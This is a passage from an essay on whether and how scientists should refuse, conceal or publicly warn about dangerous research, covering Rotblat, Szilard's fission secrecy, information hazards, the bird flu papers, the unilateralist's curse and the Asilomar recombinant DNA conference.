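Underwood's (2009) biography *Joseph Rotblat* traces Rotblat's interest in a scientists' oath to Wertenstein, who taught him that scientists are always responsible for the consequences of their work. The Scientist's *Scientists Urged to Sign Ethics Oath* describes an earlier British campaign whose first 19 signatories included three Nobel laureates. Rotblat took up the idea when he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, suggesting that new scientists take the oath when they graduate. He claimed only that it would have symbolic value and might get them to think about the wider issues.

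In 1999 he endorsed a pledge by American students in the Pugwash movement. Graduates promise to consider the ethics of their work and not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment".

Wolpert objected that the pledge would stop scientists from ever working for the army or the defence industry. He asked whether anyone would have praised Western scientists for refusing to build the atomic bomb if the Germans had then built one and won the war. Rotblat had joined the project because he feared that outcome. He could have taken the pledge before joining with a clear conscience, since he intended to prevent harm. Wolpert reads the wording as a strict ban, but it leaves so much to the scientist's intentions that it would allow a lot of weapons work.

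At a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2000, critics objected that an oath would make scientists look good without changing what they did. They also worried that opponents of a field such as stem-cell research could use one to shut it down, and doubted that scientists would ever agree on the wording. The first objection gets some support from Rotblat himself, who wrote in 1985 that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if the same situation arose.

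An oath could still help a junior scientist who wants to refuse an order, because they could cite it. The geneticist John Sulston wanted a code of conduct partly to protect scientists from employers who might prefer them to hide the truth. But Rotblat's pledge does not mention speaking in public, so a scientist could leave with a false excuse, as Rotblat had to, and still keep it.

### Koepsell's duty of restraint

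In *On Genies and Bottles*, the philosopher David Koepsell (2009) bases a duty to stop on the rules for medical experiments. He recalls that the Nuremberg Code followed the trials of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. The American Belmont Report later set out three principles for research on human subjects. Researchers must respect people and not merely use them, aim to do some good beyond satisfying their curiosity, and protect the vulnerable.

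These principles protect a volunteer in a vaccine trial, but they don't cover the people a virus might kill if it escaped from the laboratory. Koepsell sees no good reason to limit them to volunteers. He treats all of humanity as the subject of research that could cause a catastrophe, and concludes that scientists sometimes have a duty not to do such research, or at least not to spread what they learn.

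Koepsell applies this to smallpox. Once doctors had eradicated the disease in the wild, the United States and the Soviet Union could have destroyed their frozen stocks of the virus, but some scientists argued for keeping them. Researchers later justified experiments on the virus by citing the risk that terrorists might obtain it. He finds this circular, since there would have been little to fear if the two countries had destroyed the stocks.

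He gives the name "eventual" fallacy to the argument that someone will make a discovery eventually, so one may as well make it now. This would justify research into anything at all. He suggests a rough test in its place, under which a scientist may investigate something very dangerous only if

L + P > R

where L is the likelihood that others will discover and use it, P is the potential benefit of investigating now, and R is the risk. One of his examples is ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. He gives it an L of 99, a P of 0 and an R of 100, so nobody should study it. For smallpox he suggests 70, 10 and 90, which also fails.

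The test isn't very good. All the numbers are guesses, and ice-nine fails by only one point. Adding L to P is a bigger problem, because it can permit research that helps nobody. If L for smallpox were 95 and P were 0, the research would pass. Multiplying L by P would make more sense, because the chance that others will make a discovery is a reason to make it first only if doing so would help.

His comparison with medicine is more convincing, but it may support more than he intends. He notes that abuses of human subjects continued until institutions began to oversee the research, which suggests that personal restraint, the core of his proposal, won't be enough. Medical ethics also relies heavily on consent. Scientists can't get consent from every person, but starting a public debate would come closer to asking for it than deciding privately whether to stop or continue. The comparison therefore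 supports a duty to start debate as well as a duty to stop.

### If someone else will do the work

Even if "someone will do it eventually" can't justify everything, it is often true, and when it is, refusing may not change much. Suppose a company employs the microbiologist to prepare her plastic-eating bacterium for landfill sites. With her in charge, it will be ready in 100 weeks, and there is a 10% chance that it will escape and destroy a city's wiring. If she leaves, the company will hire someone slightly less able, who will need 105 weeks and make a few more mistakes, raising the risk to 11%.

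The numbers in this example are all invented. If she explains in public why she left, there is a 20% chance that the regulator will ban the release. If she gives the same warning but keeps her job, people will take her less seriously and the chance of a ban falls to 10%. She could also stay and press her managers to use a strain that dies outside landfill. There is a 30% chance that they would agree, which would cut the risk to 2%.

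| What she does | Chance of disaster | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays and says nothing | 10% | |
| Leaves and says nothing | 11% | |
| Leaves and warns the public | 8.8% | 80% of 11% |
| Stays and warns the public | 9% | 90% of 10% |
| Stays and presses for the safer strain | 7.6% | 70% of 10%, plus 30% of 2% |

If she leaves quietly, she delays the project by five weeks and makes it slightly more dangerous, because her replacement is less able to make the bacterium safe. The delay helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare, and nobody knows there is anything to prepare for. Leaving would reduce the danger if she designed weapons, because a less able replacement would make them less deadly.

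Leaving publicly does better because it comes with a warning. Giving up a salary makes the scientist more believable, and people who resign from AI companies in protest are presumably hoping partly for that. But she would do better to keep her job and give the warning anyway if a current employee's warning had more than a 12% chance of producing a ban. Pressing for the safer strain is also better than resigning publicly if there is more than a 15% chance that her managers will agree.

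The example leaves out what she does next. Rotblat spent the rest of his career on medical uses of physics, which may have done more good than his resignation. The example also treats her as the only person deciding. If everyone qualified for the post refused it, the company would have no replacement to hire. Wiener's contemporaries would have found such a collective refusal difficult, because by the early space age military agencies directly or indirectly paid for most jobs in science, according to Dissent's *Arms and the Man*.

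Some people would refuse to work on a dangerous technology even if refusing led to a worse outcome. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and hears of a job developing them. If he turns it down, it will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Williams thought it wasn't obvious whether George should take the job, because people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, more than for what others do. This is a good reason for George not to make weapons, but not a reason to keep quiet about them.

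### Influence from the inside

Scientists who stay often say that they can do more good from the inside. This was true in the example, because the managers might have listened. But managers sometimes ignore advice, and sometimes they accept it and use it badly. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* retells Weizenbaum's story of scientists who wanted to stop the bombing of Vietnam. They felt that opposing it on moral grounds was not enough, so they suggested an alternative, a barrier that made widespread use of landmines. The United States built a version of it and continued to bomb.

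One failure doesn't show that insiders never succeed. Their successes may be harder to see, since an insider who talks her managers out of a bad idea may never tell anyone. But the argument for staying is suspiciously convenient for people who like their jobs. Weizenbaum mocked essays on computers and society that end by claiming only computer scientists can protect the world from computers and asking for more money for computer research.

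An insider's influence often depends on not embarrassing the people she hopes to persuade, which gives her a reason to put off speaking in public. The Los Alamos scientists who wanted to wait for the test left very little time for a debate before Hiroshima. A scientist who stays in order to warn can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what would make her leave or speak out, and telling a colleague. Rotblat had joined the project only because he feared a German bomb, so he knew his reason was gone when he learned that Germany had abandoned its effort.

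## The view that some dangers are better raised in private

Joseph Rotblat kept quiet about why he left Los Alamos because security officers insisted. Other scientists have chosen to warn only those who could act on a danger, because they feared a public warning would help the wrong people. Leo Szilard took this view in 1939.

### Szilard's campaign for silence

In a nuclear chain reaction, a particle called a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split further atoms. Szilard had worried about such a reaction since 1933, before anyone knew of an atom that could sustain one. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes Szilard's 1935 suggestion that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found the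 idea of secrecy alien.

When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to keep any further results secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and that their colleague I. I. Rabi told him 10% isn't remote if you might die of it.

Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was likely to run the same experiments. But he said the letter was only meant to help Joliot understand a cable that might follow. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea of secrecy, and in mid-March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

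Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing at Columbia University. The Columbia physicists finished writing up their results on March 15, the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but after a long argument with Szilard and Edward Teller he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers. When he heard about the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the crucial number, how many neutrons each split releases, was still unpublished.

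Szilard and his friends then recruited other physicists. Under their plan, authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Copies would go only to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The prominent British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft supported the plan and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A rival group in Washington promised to withhold its results. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work, but he agreed too.

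The French cabled around April 5 that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had learned of an American news release about the Washington group's work, and they probably saw a later one that wrongly credited that group with the French team's discovery. Joliot also disliked secrecy on principle, the team needed to be first to get money for nuclear power, and they thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr.

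Joliot decided to publish, and the Columbia group followed. His team's estimate of the crucial number appeared on April 22. It led one physicist to warn the British government and three others to write to the German authorities, and official research started in both countries. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort nearly succeeded and then "failed disastrously". "Disastrously" may be a little strong, since the paper alerted Britain as well as Germany.

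After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists mostly continued. Szilard held back a paper of his own in February 1940 and persuaded a graduate student to hold back his thesis. He also proposed paying young physicists who gave up a publication, because they had not yet established their reputations. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, but the head of Fermi's department eventually sided with Szilard.

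In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a revealing paper by two Berkeley physicists who hadn't noticed its connection with fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just joined a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks physicists were censoring all American fission research without any government involvement.

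The carbon measurement is the best evidence that secrecy achieved something. German scientists made the same measurement later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable for a reactor. They turned to heavy water but never had enough of it. If Fermi had published, they might have found their mistake, and Weart thinks this could "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. He is right to hedge, because a German bomb would still have needed an enormous industrial effort. Secrecy also helped only because the Germans made an error, which nobody in New York could have counted on.

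*Leo Szilard*, a history on the website of the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information, describes self-censorship as largely collapsing when Joliot refused to cooperate. That is accurate for 1939 but leaves out Breit's success a year later. By then, a great deal was already in print. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes seminars on reactors and atomic bombs by young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who were not experts on these topics and relied on the copious prewar literature. Secrecy kept a few important results from Germany, but it came too late to hide the idea of a bomb.

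### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard wanted governments to know what he was keeping secret from everyone else. In the summer of 1939, he worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, and he asked Albert Einstein to help him warn the Belgians. The planned warning became a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on August 2. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), the letter encouraged the United States to begin building an atomic bomb.

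The private warning worked slowly. Roosevelt received the letter in October and appointed a committee, which promised $6,000, mostly for graphite, and then did almost nothing for months. Szilard had campaigned for secrecy, but he had to threaten publication to get the government's attention. In early 1940 he wrote a paper on how to build a reactor, and Einstein let the White House know that it would be published unless someone held it up. The committee then met again.

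Szilard and Einstein had no say in what happened next. In June 1940 the committee's chairman dissolved an advisory group that included Szilard and Fermi, partly because he feared awkward questions in Congress if non-citizens had recommended spending a lot of money. Five years later Szilard petitioned against using the bomb on Japan. Einstein eventually called signing the letter a great mistake, though he thought the danger of a German bomb partly excused him.

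The letter was only one cause of the American programme, and British calculations in 1940 and 1941 probably did more to convince officials that a bomb was practical. A public warning would have let other people object, though it wouldn't have given the scientists control over what the government did. In 1939 the German authorities would have learned little from it that their own physicists hadn't told them in April.

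### When the warning is the danger

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the possibility that it will spread, where the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his types matter most here:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a bomb.
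- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A capable engineer may need only the idea, or the news that somebody has made it work.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and a warning tells him which ones frighten the experts.

Nobody could have built an artilect from de Garis's lectures, so they contained no data hazard. They could still have been an attention hazard, and some people now complain that warnings about superhuman AI sped up the race to build it.

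The best-known example of an attention hazard comes from al-Qaeda. In 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, bought computers in Kabul that members of the group had used. One file was a 1999 memo to a colleague by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. He wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make.

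This is one man's explanation, and he might have become interested anyway, since a Japanese cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground four years earlier. But it is unusually direct evidence that a warning can reach people who would misuse it.

It also suggests that the damage came from the claim that the weapons were easy to make, which Zawahiri mentioned and which is doubtful. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) draw on years of taking part in meetings about biosecurity and synthetic biology. They argue that policymakers overlook tacit knowledge, the skills that scientists learn by practice and can't easily write down. State weapons programmes also needed different teams for research, production and testing, and struggled to make them work together. A scientist who warns that anyone could make a weapon in a kitchen is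 therefore probably wrong, and her mistake makes the weapon more attractive. She could leave that claim out without losing much of the warning.

Their argument also weakens the case for secrecy. If a paper gives a reader only a small part of what he needs, withholding it protects the public less than it seems to. Trying to withhold it can also backfire. Bostrom points out that an enemy who notices that people are hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

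Bostrom describes another hazard, in which serious researchers avoid a topic that attracts cranks because they don't want to look like cranks themselves. A sensational public warning, like de Garis's forecast of a war, can make them more likely to avoid it, and quietly approaching a few respected researchers may achieve more.

### The quarrel over the bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka sent the results of their ferret experiments with bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. The editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, to review the papers. In December the board asked the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

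From then on, the dispute was about publicity. The board was content for everyone to know that such a virus was possible. Supporters of full publication said that laboratories worldwide needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. In January 2012 flu researchers announced their 60-day pause, partly to win public understanding, and a World Health Organization meeting in February agreed that this was too short.

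*Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues, 2022) reports that the board heard from both scientists in March 2012 and changed its mind. It recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and Fouchier's after further revision. It now thought that immediate misuse was unlikely and that the work might help countries watch for and prepare for a pandemic. Both papers came out that year.

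The attempt to withhold the details failed, but the argument about it changed how the United States funded such research. In 2013 officials published seven conditions for funding this kind of experiment on bird flu. For example, researchers had to show that they had no safer way to answer the same question, and they had to expect to share the results widely. It is much better to decide at the funding stage, because if a result would be too dangerous to publish, the funder can refuse to pay for the experiment and nobody has to keep a secret afterwards.

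It is also more realistic than relying on journals. Bezuidenhout and Morrison (2016), in *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, report that the editors of 23 journals proposed security reviews of risky papers in 2003 and that many journals adopted them, but by 2016 no journal had rejected a paper on security grounds. Researchers also get conflicting instructions. The Wellcome Trust, a large British funder, asked applicants both to consider whether anyone could misuse their results and to make their data available with as few restrictions as possible.

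The dispute continued despite the new conditions. Simon Wain-Hobson, an HIV researcher at the Pasteur Institute, objected that flu researchers had ended the pause themselves, without the views of funders, governments and international organisations. In December 2013, 56 scientists asked the European Commission for an analysis of the risks and benefits. The American government stopped funding some of the research in October 2014 and promised a new policy. Public criticism was probably one reason, but Shinomiya and colleagues describe the funding pause as part of the response to laboratory accidents that year. About 75 employees of the Centers for Disease Control may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government laboratory.

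The editors, the board and the two scientists might have reached the same decision about the two papers if they had settled everything privately, but they would have been much less likely to ask whether taxpayers should fund the next experiment.

### The unilateralist's curse

Joliot's decision to publish undid everyone else's restraint. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations like this, in which any member of a group can act alone and affect everybody.

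Suppose 20 laboratories have each bred the bacterium that eats PVC, and that announcing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory's head thinks it over independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to announce it. The chance that any one of them keeps quiet is 95%, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. That leaves a 64% chance that somebody speaks. In general, if n people each wrongly speak with probability p, the chance that at least one speaks is

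1 − (1 − p)^n

| People who could speak | If each errs 1% of the time | If each errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Nobody in the example is selfish or especially careless. The person who speaks is whoever has most overestimated the benefits of speaking, and a larger group is likely to contain someone with a larger error. Bostrom and his coauthors derive p by assuming that each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If errors follow a bell curve and the act's true value is one standard deviation below zero, each person has about a 16% chance of misjudging the act as worthwhile. In a group of four, the chance that at least one person acts is then about 50%.

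The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Scientists who read the same journals and go to the same conferences tend to make the same mistakes, and if all 20 always erred together, the chance of an announcement would be only 5%. The calculation also assumes that everyone wants what is best for the public. Joliot's team didn't quite fit this assumption, since they also wanted credit and money, and they knew from the cables that others disagreed.

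Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Someone in this situation who wants to serve the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They suggest three ways to do it:

- Members of the group can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may be impossible if they don't know who the others are, or if sharing the evidence is itself the danger.
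- Each person can ask how good the act would look if everyone else had judged it harmful, and act only if it still seems worthwhile. In one of their examples, an estimated benefit above zero is enough for someone deciding alone, but with four people each should wait for a benefit as large as a typical error.
- Each person can keep her own opinion but defer in action, for example to the law, to a majority vote, or to her best guess about how a vote would go.

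They cite the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research as a case in which scientists followed the third approach by waiting until they could agree on rules.

The principle would have stopped some people who were right to speak. Bostrom and coauthors discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so Ellsberg would have stayed quiet if he had followed an imaginary vote among them. Bostrom and coauthors admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, and an online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this admission. Bostrom and coauthors reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that the curse could have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

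The strength of this argument depends on whether scientists are too eager or too timid to speak. Suppose a danger should be public, but each of the 20 laboratory heads has only a 10% chance of being willing to say so. There is an 88% chance that someone will speak if they act independently, but they will almost certainly keep quiet if they hold a vote. Speaking up often harms a scientist's career, so scientists may be too timid about warnings in their own field at least as often as they are too eager.

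In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but thinks society usually manages the problem. For example, a chemist with a promising but risky drug needn't agonise over it, because later trials exist to catch the side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated areas and new technologies. Pioneers often work in these conditions, so they can't assume somebody else will correct their mistakes.

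A private warning can also be a unilateral act. In their 2016 paper, Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Rotblat, who told his colleagues about the possibility of a bomb and, they say, triggered the British project. This overstates his role, since the British government had already received a warning in the spring of 1939. But a private warning to a minister can start an arms race as easily as a newspaper article can, and fewer people will be in a position to object.

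### Leaving the decision to those in power

Critics of private warnings can argue that when scientists choose whom to warn, they also choose who decides what to do. Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, and by 1945 a small committee was deciding in secret whether to use it on cities. The scientists' public campaign after August 1945 was partly an attempt to regain a say in such decisions.

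Bostrom himself warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that many insiders get their power mainly from access to secrets and so naturally see publication as a threat to national security. Scientists face the same temptation. A researcher who tells only her funder and three rival laboratories about a danger is telling only people who want the work to continue.

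"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" raises this problem in discussing who should vote. The paper mostly considers a vote among the people able to act. But it points out that millions of others may bear the consequences, and that some people are unable to act only because they thought the project was a bad idea and never developed the ability. A vote among the 20 laboratories would leave out every biologist who refused to breed the bacterium.

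This objection is strong against keeping a matter private for good, but much weaker against a short delay. Someone who finds a fault in a power station's controls can reasonably give the operator a month to repair it before telling the newspapers. The public loses little because it has hardly any choice to make. But when the question is whether to develop a technology at all, private discussion can go on until it is too late for the public to say no.

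### Saying that a danger exists without saying how to cause it

Scientists can often avoid the conflict by publicising the danger and keeping the method private. Voters can discuss whether to fund experiments on bird flu without knowing which genetic changes made the virus spread. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because its staff thought secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. Publishing the mechanism was a way to attack that secrecy, but people could have argued about the arms race without knowing how the bomb worked.

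Warning the public while withholding the technical details works less well when knowing that the danger exists reveals most of the secret. In 1939, Szilard could hardly have told the public that a bomb might be possible without also telling physicists what to work on next, since both followed from the news that fission releases several neutrons. A warning reveals less if it comes before anyone can build the technology, as when biologists warned about mirror life in 2024, though it may still attract attention.

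Withholding the method also makes the warning harder to check. If a virologist says her results are frightening but only approved colleagues may see them, the public has to trust her or the people who approved them. An independent panel with full access can help. The American board, whose members came from public health, law enforcement and scientific publishing as well as biology, was an attempt at one. But the board reversed its advice within about three months, and outsiders who hadn't seen the details couldn't tell which judgment was better.

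## The view that scientists should not set the terms of the debate

Some historians and social scientists think scientists can do wrong even when they start a public debate about a danger, if they also decide what the debate is about, who takes part and when it begins. Their main example is how biologists handled recombinant DNA in the 1970s, which many scientists regard as a model of responsible science.

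### From a warning letter to a moratorium

In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from bacteria. The virus could cause tumours in mice. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if the combined DNA got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists grow in laboratories and that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put the DNA into *E. coli*, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he held off further work because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe.

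Other researchers soon gave *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance. In June 1973 biologists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to send a letter to the National Academy of Sciences and its medical counterpart. The conference's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote in it that some hybrid molecules might be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public. They suggested a committee that could recommend guidelines "should that seem necessary". The biologists also voted, by a much narrower margin, to publish the letter. In October The Spectator (1973) reported on it for British readers.

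The Academy asked Berg for advice, and he assembled a committee. Their open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile research. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this work, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting of "involved scientists".

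Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared the appeal by Berg's group with Szilard's campaign for secrecy in 1939. But Szilard wanted the research in his field to continue, whereas Berg's group wanted some research in theirs to stop and publicly explained why. Many biologists protested, but as far as anyone knows they all observed the moratorium.

### What the Asilomar conference decided

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, of whom 83 were from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. (The National Library of Medicine counts only 16 journalists.) The organisers invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA experiments, experts on the hazards, and others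 chosen by the session chairmen. They limited the numbers because they wanted a frank discussion. Journalists could attend if they published nothing until the conference ended.

On the last day the participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted on it by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume with suitable containment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) described four levels of containment, from wearing laboratory coats and not eating or smoking at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers asked researchers to keep postponing a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

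The "Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules" (1975) gave the head of each laboratory a "clear responsibility" to tell staff about the hazards before starting experiments, but it included no requirement to tell the people who lived nearby.

The NIH issued guidelines based on these recommendations in July 1976. For some experiments, researchers now had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines weren't law, but the NIH could withhold funding from researchers who ignored them.

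### What the organisers left off the agenda

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by telling participants that they would not discuss biological warfare or the use of the technology to alter human genes. The programme did include a session on "ethical and legal concerns". But one of the four non-scientists who took part recalls in *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) that his job was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped. A scientist could heed that warning without asking whether anyone should redesign living things.

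Inf'OGM (2025), a French site critical of genetically modified organisms, reports that the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in 1975 that the conference had not explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications, which might eventually include the genetic engineering of people.

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say the omission of speculative applications from the discussions at Asilomar was "deliberate", because there was too little time and they thought it premature to discuss applications that were not imminent.

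This is a good reply about editing human embryos, which nobody could do precisely for another forty years, but a poor one about commercial use. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that companies such as Merck and General Electric had sent researchers to the conference. He adds that a few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. The inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the letter calling for the moratorium. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, three months before the NIH issued its guidelines.

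Cobb thinks that if the patent had become public before the meeting, people would have seen self-regulation as a way of getting rich quick. That may be unfair to Berg, who had no part in the patent. But a participant who knew about it would have had good reason to ask who would profit from resuming the research, and the agenda did not cover that question.

By the time of the Asilomar meeting, the Soviet Union had begun a large secret biological weapons programme, and according to Cobb, members of the Soviet delegation were involved in it. They would probably not have admitted this if someone had raised the matter. The organisers could assume that the subject of deliberate misuse was closed, because most governments had recently agreed to ban biological weapons. They could also have argued that discussing weapons in public would give people ideas, but Berg and Singer give a different reason.

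### The organisers' defence

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, argues that scientists gained the public's trust because they raised the danger themselves, despite strong incentives to keep quiet and continue their work. Nobody had been hurt, and no reporter had exposed them. The scientists accepted limits on their own experiments and let journalists watch them argue. Berg notes that over the next thirty years, scientists did hundreds of millions of experiments with recombinant DNA without any documented harm to public health.

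The safety record can't show that the moratorium was a good idea, because the experiments may never have been dangerous. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations. But scientists have to decide based on what they know at the time, and in 1974 they had very little data. The organisers made the rules strict at first and planned to relax them as evidence came in, which is what happened.

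Berg's evidence for public trust is weaker. He mentions that people praised the scientists and that Congress passed no restrictive law. But Congress considered several bills, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, was worried enough to hold its own hearings in 1976. Berg didn't feel very trusted at the time either. In 1977 he wrote to a senator that "this exercise in science and public policy has become nightmarish and disastrous".

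By 2004 Berg doubted that the same approach would work for stem cells or genetically modified food. Those disputes involved economic interests and deeply held religious and ethical views, and he expected a similar conference to end in acrimony. He thought only politics and majority rule could settle them. He and his critics agree on this more than either side tends to admit, but they disagree about whether recombinant DNA was ever a purely technical matter, as he believed.

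### How a question about society became a question about containment

Sheldon Krimsky, who studied science policy at Tufts University and sat on the board that reviewed the research for the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the case against Asilomar in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). The historian Susan Wright developed the argument in *Molecular Politics* (1994), which compares American and British policy. Both argue that the scientists made a large social question manageable by reducing it to a technical one.

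If the question is how to stop bacteria from escaping, molecular biologists seem to be the right people to answer it, and better filters and weaker bacteria seem to be the right answer. Asking whether the army will use the technology, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere, then seems off topic, so the scientists never had to debate these questions. Wright adds that the controls later loosened partly because of new evidence about the hazards, but also because of commercial and political pressure.

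The organisers don't dispute the basic facts. Berg writes that the participants "had a stake in having the science move forward" and in not leaving the rules to others. Their self-interest doesn't make the safety rules bad, and biologists were the obvious people to decide which bacteria to weaken. A three-day meeting also has to leave out most questions. The narrow agenda did more damage afterwards, when the NIH guidelines covered the same hazards and no other body took up the remaining questions with similar authority.

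### Who decides when the public may enter

In 2015 Sheila Jasanoff, J. Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha revived this criticism in *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. Jasanoff and Hurlbut study how science and democracy relate, and Saha is a biomedical engineer. They argue that scientists at Asilomar, under the guise of responsible self-regulation, shaped the kinds of regulation society was allowed to consider. They quote Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

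Critics also object to scientists controlling when the debate happens. Berg says the organisers accepted that other issues would be dealt with as they became "imminent and estimable". Hurlbut has pointed out that in practice scientists judge when that is. If they say a possibility is too remote to discuss, the public has to wait until they call it imminent. By then, researchers have built careers on it and companies have invested in it, so it is much harder to refuse.

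Jasanoff and colleagues' main evidence that it matters who sets the terms is the fight over genetically modified crops. The Asilomar participants did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, because they felt unable to assess the risks reliably. They also did not discuss patents or the effects on farmers. Twenty years later, activists destroyed test plots, shoppers boycotted the food and governments restricted imports. Jasanoff and colleagues see this as citizens reopening the questions that Asilomar had closed. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, concludes that scientific self-regulation may secure public acquiescence in the short run but has ended up producing "reactive distrust".

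The history doesn't support this conclusion very well. The Asilomar conference also preceded genetically engineered insulin, which people accepted with little fuss. The United States, where the scientists' approach had the most influence, had a milder conflict over genetically engineered crops than Europe did. Many European shoppers had just lived through the mad cow disease scandal, in which officials had told them beef was safe, and most had probably never heard of Asilomar. The conference can't explain both the acceptance of insulin and the rejection of the crops, so it is weak evidence for either Hurlbut's distrust or Berg's trust.

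The conflict over the crops shows that people cared about questions the scientists had left out. That is a reason to have a wider debate, whether or not such a debate would have prevented the conflict.

### The deficit model

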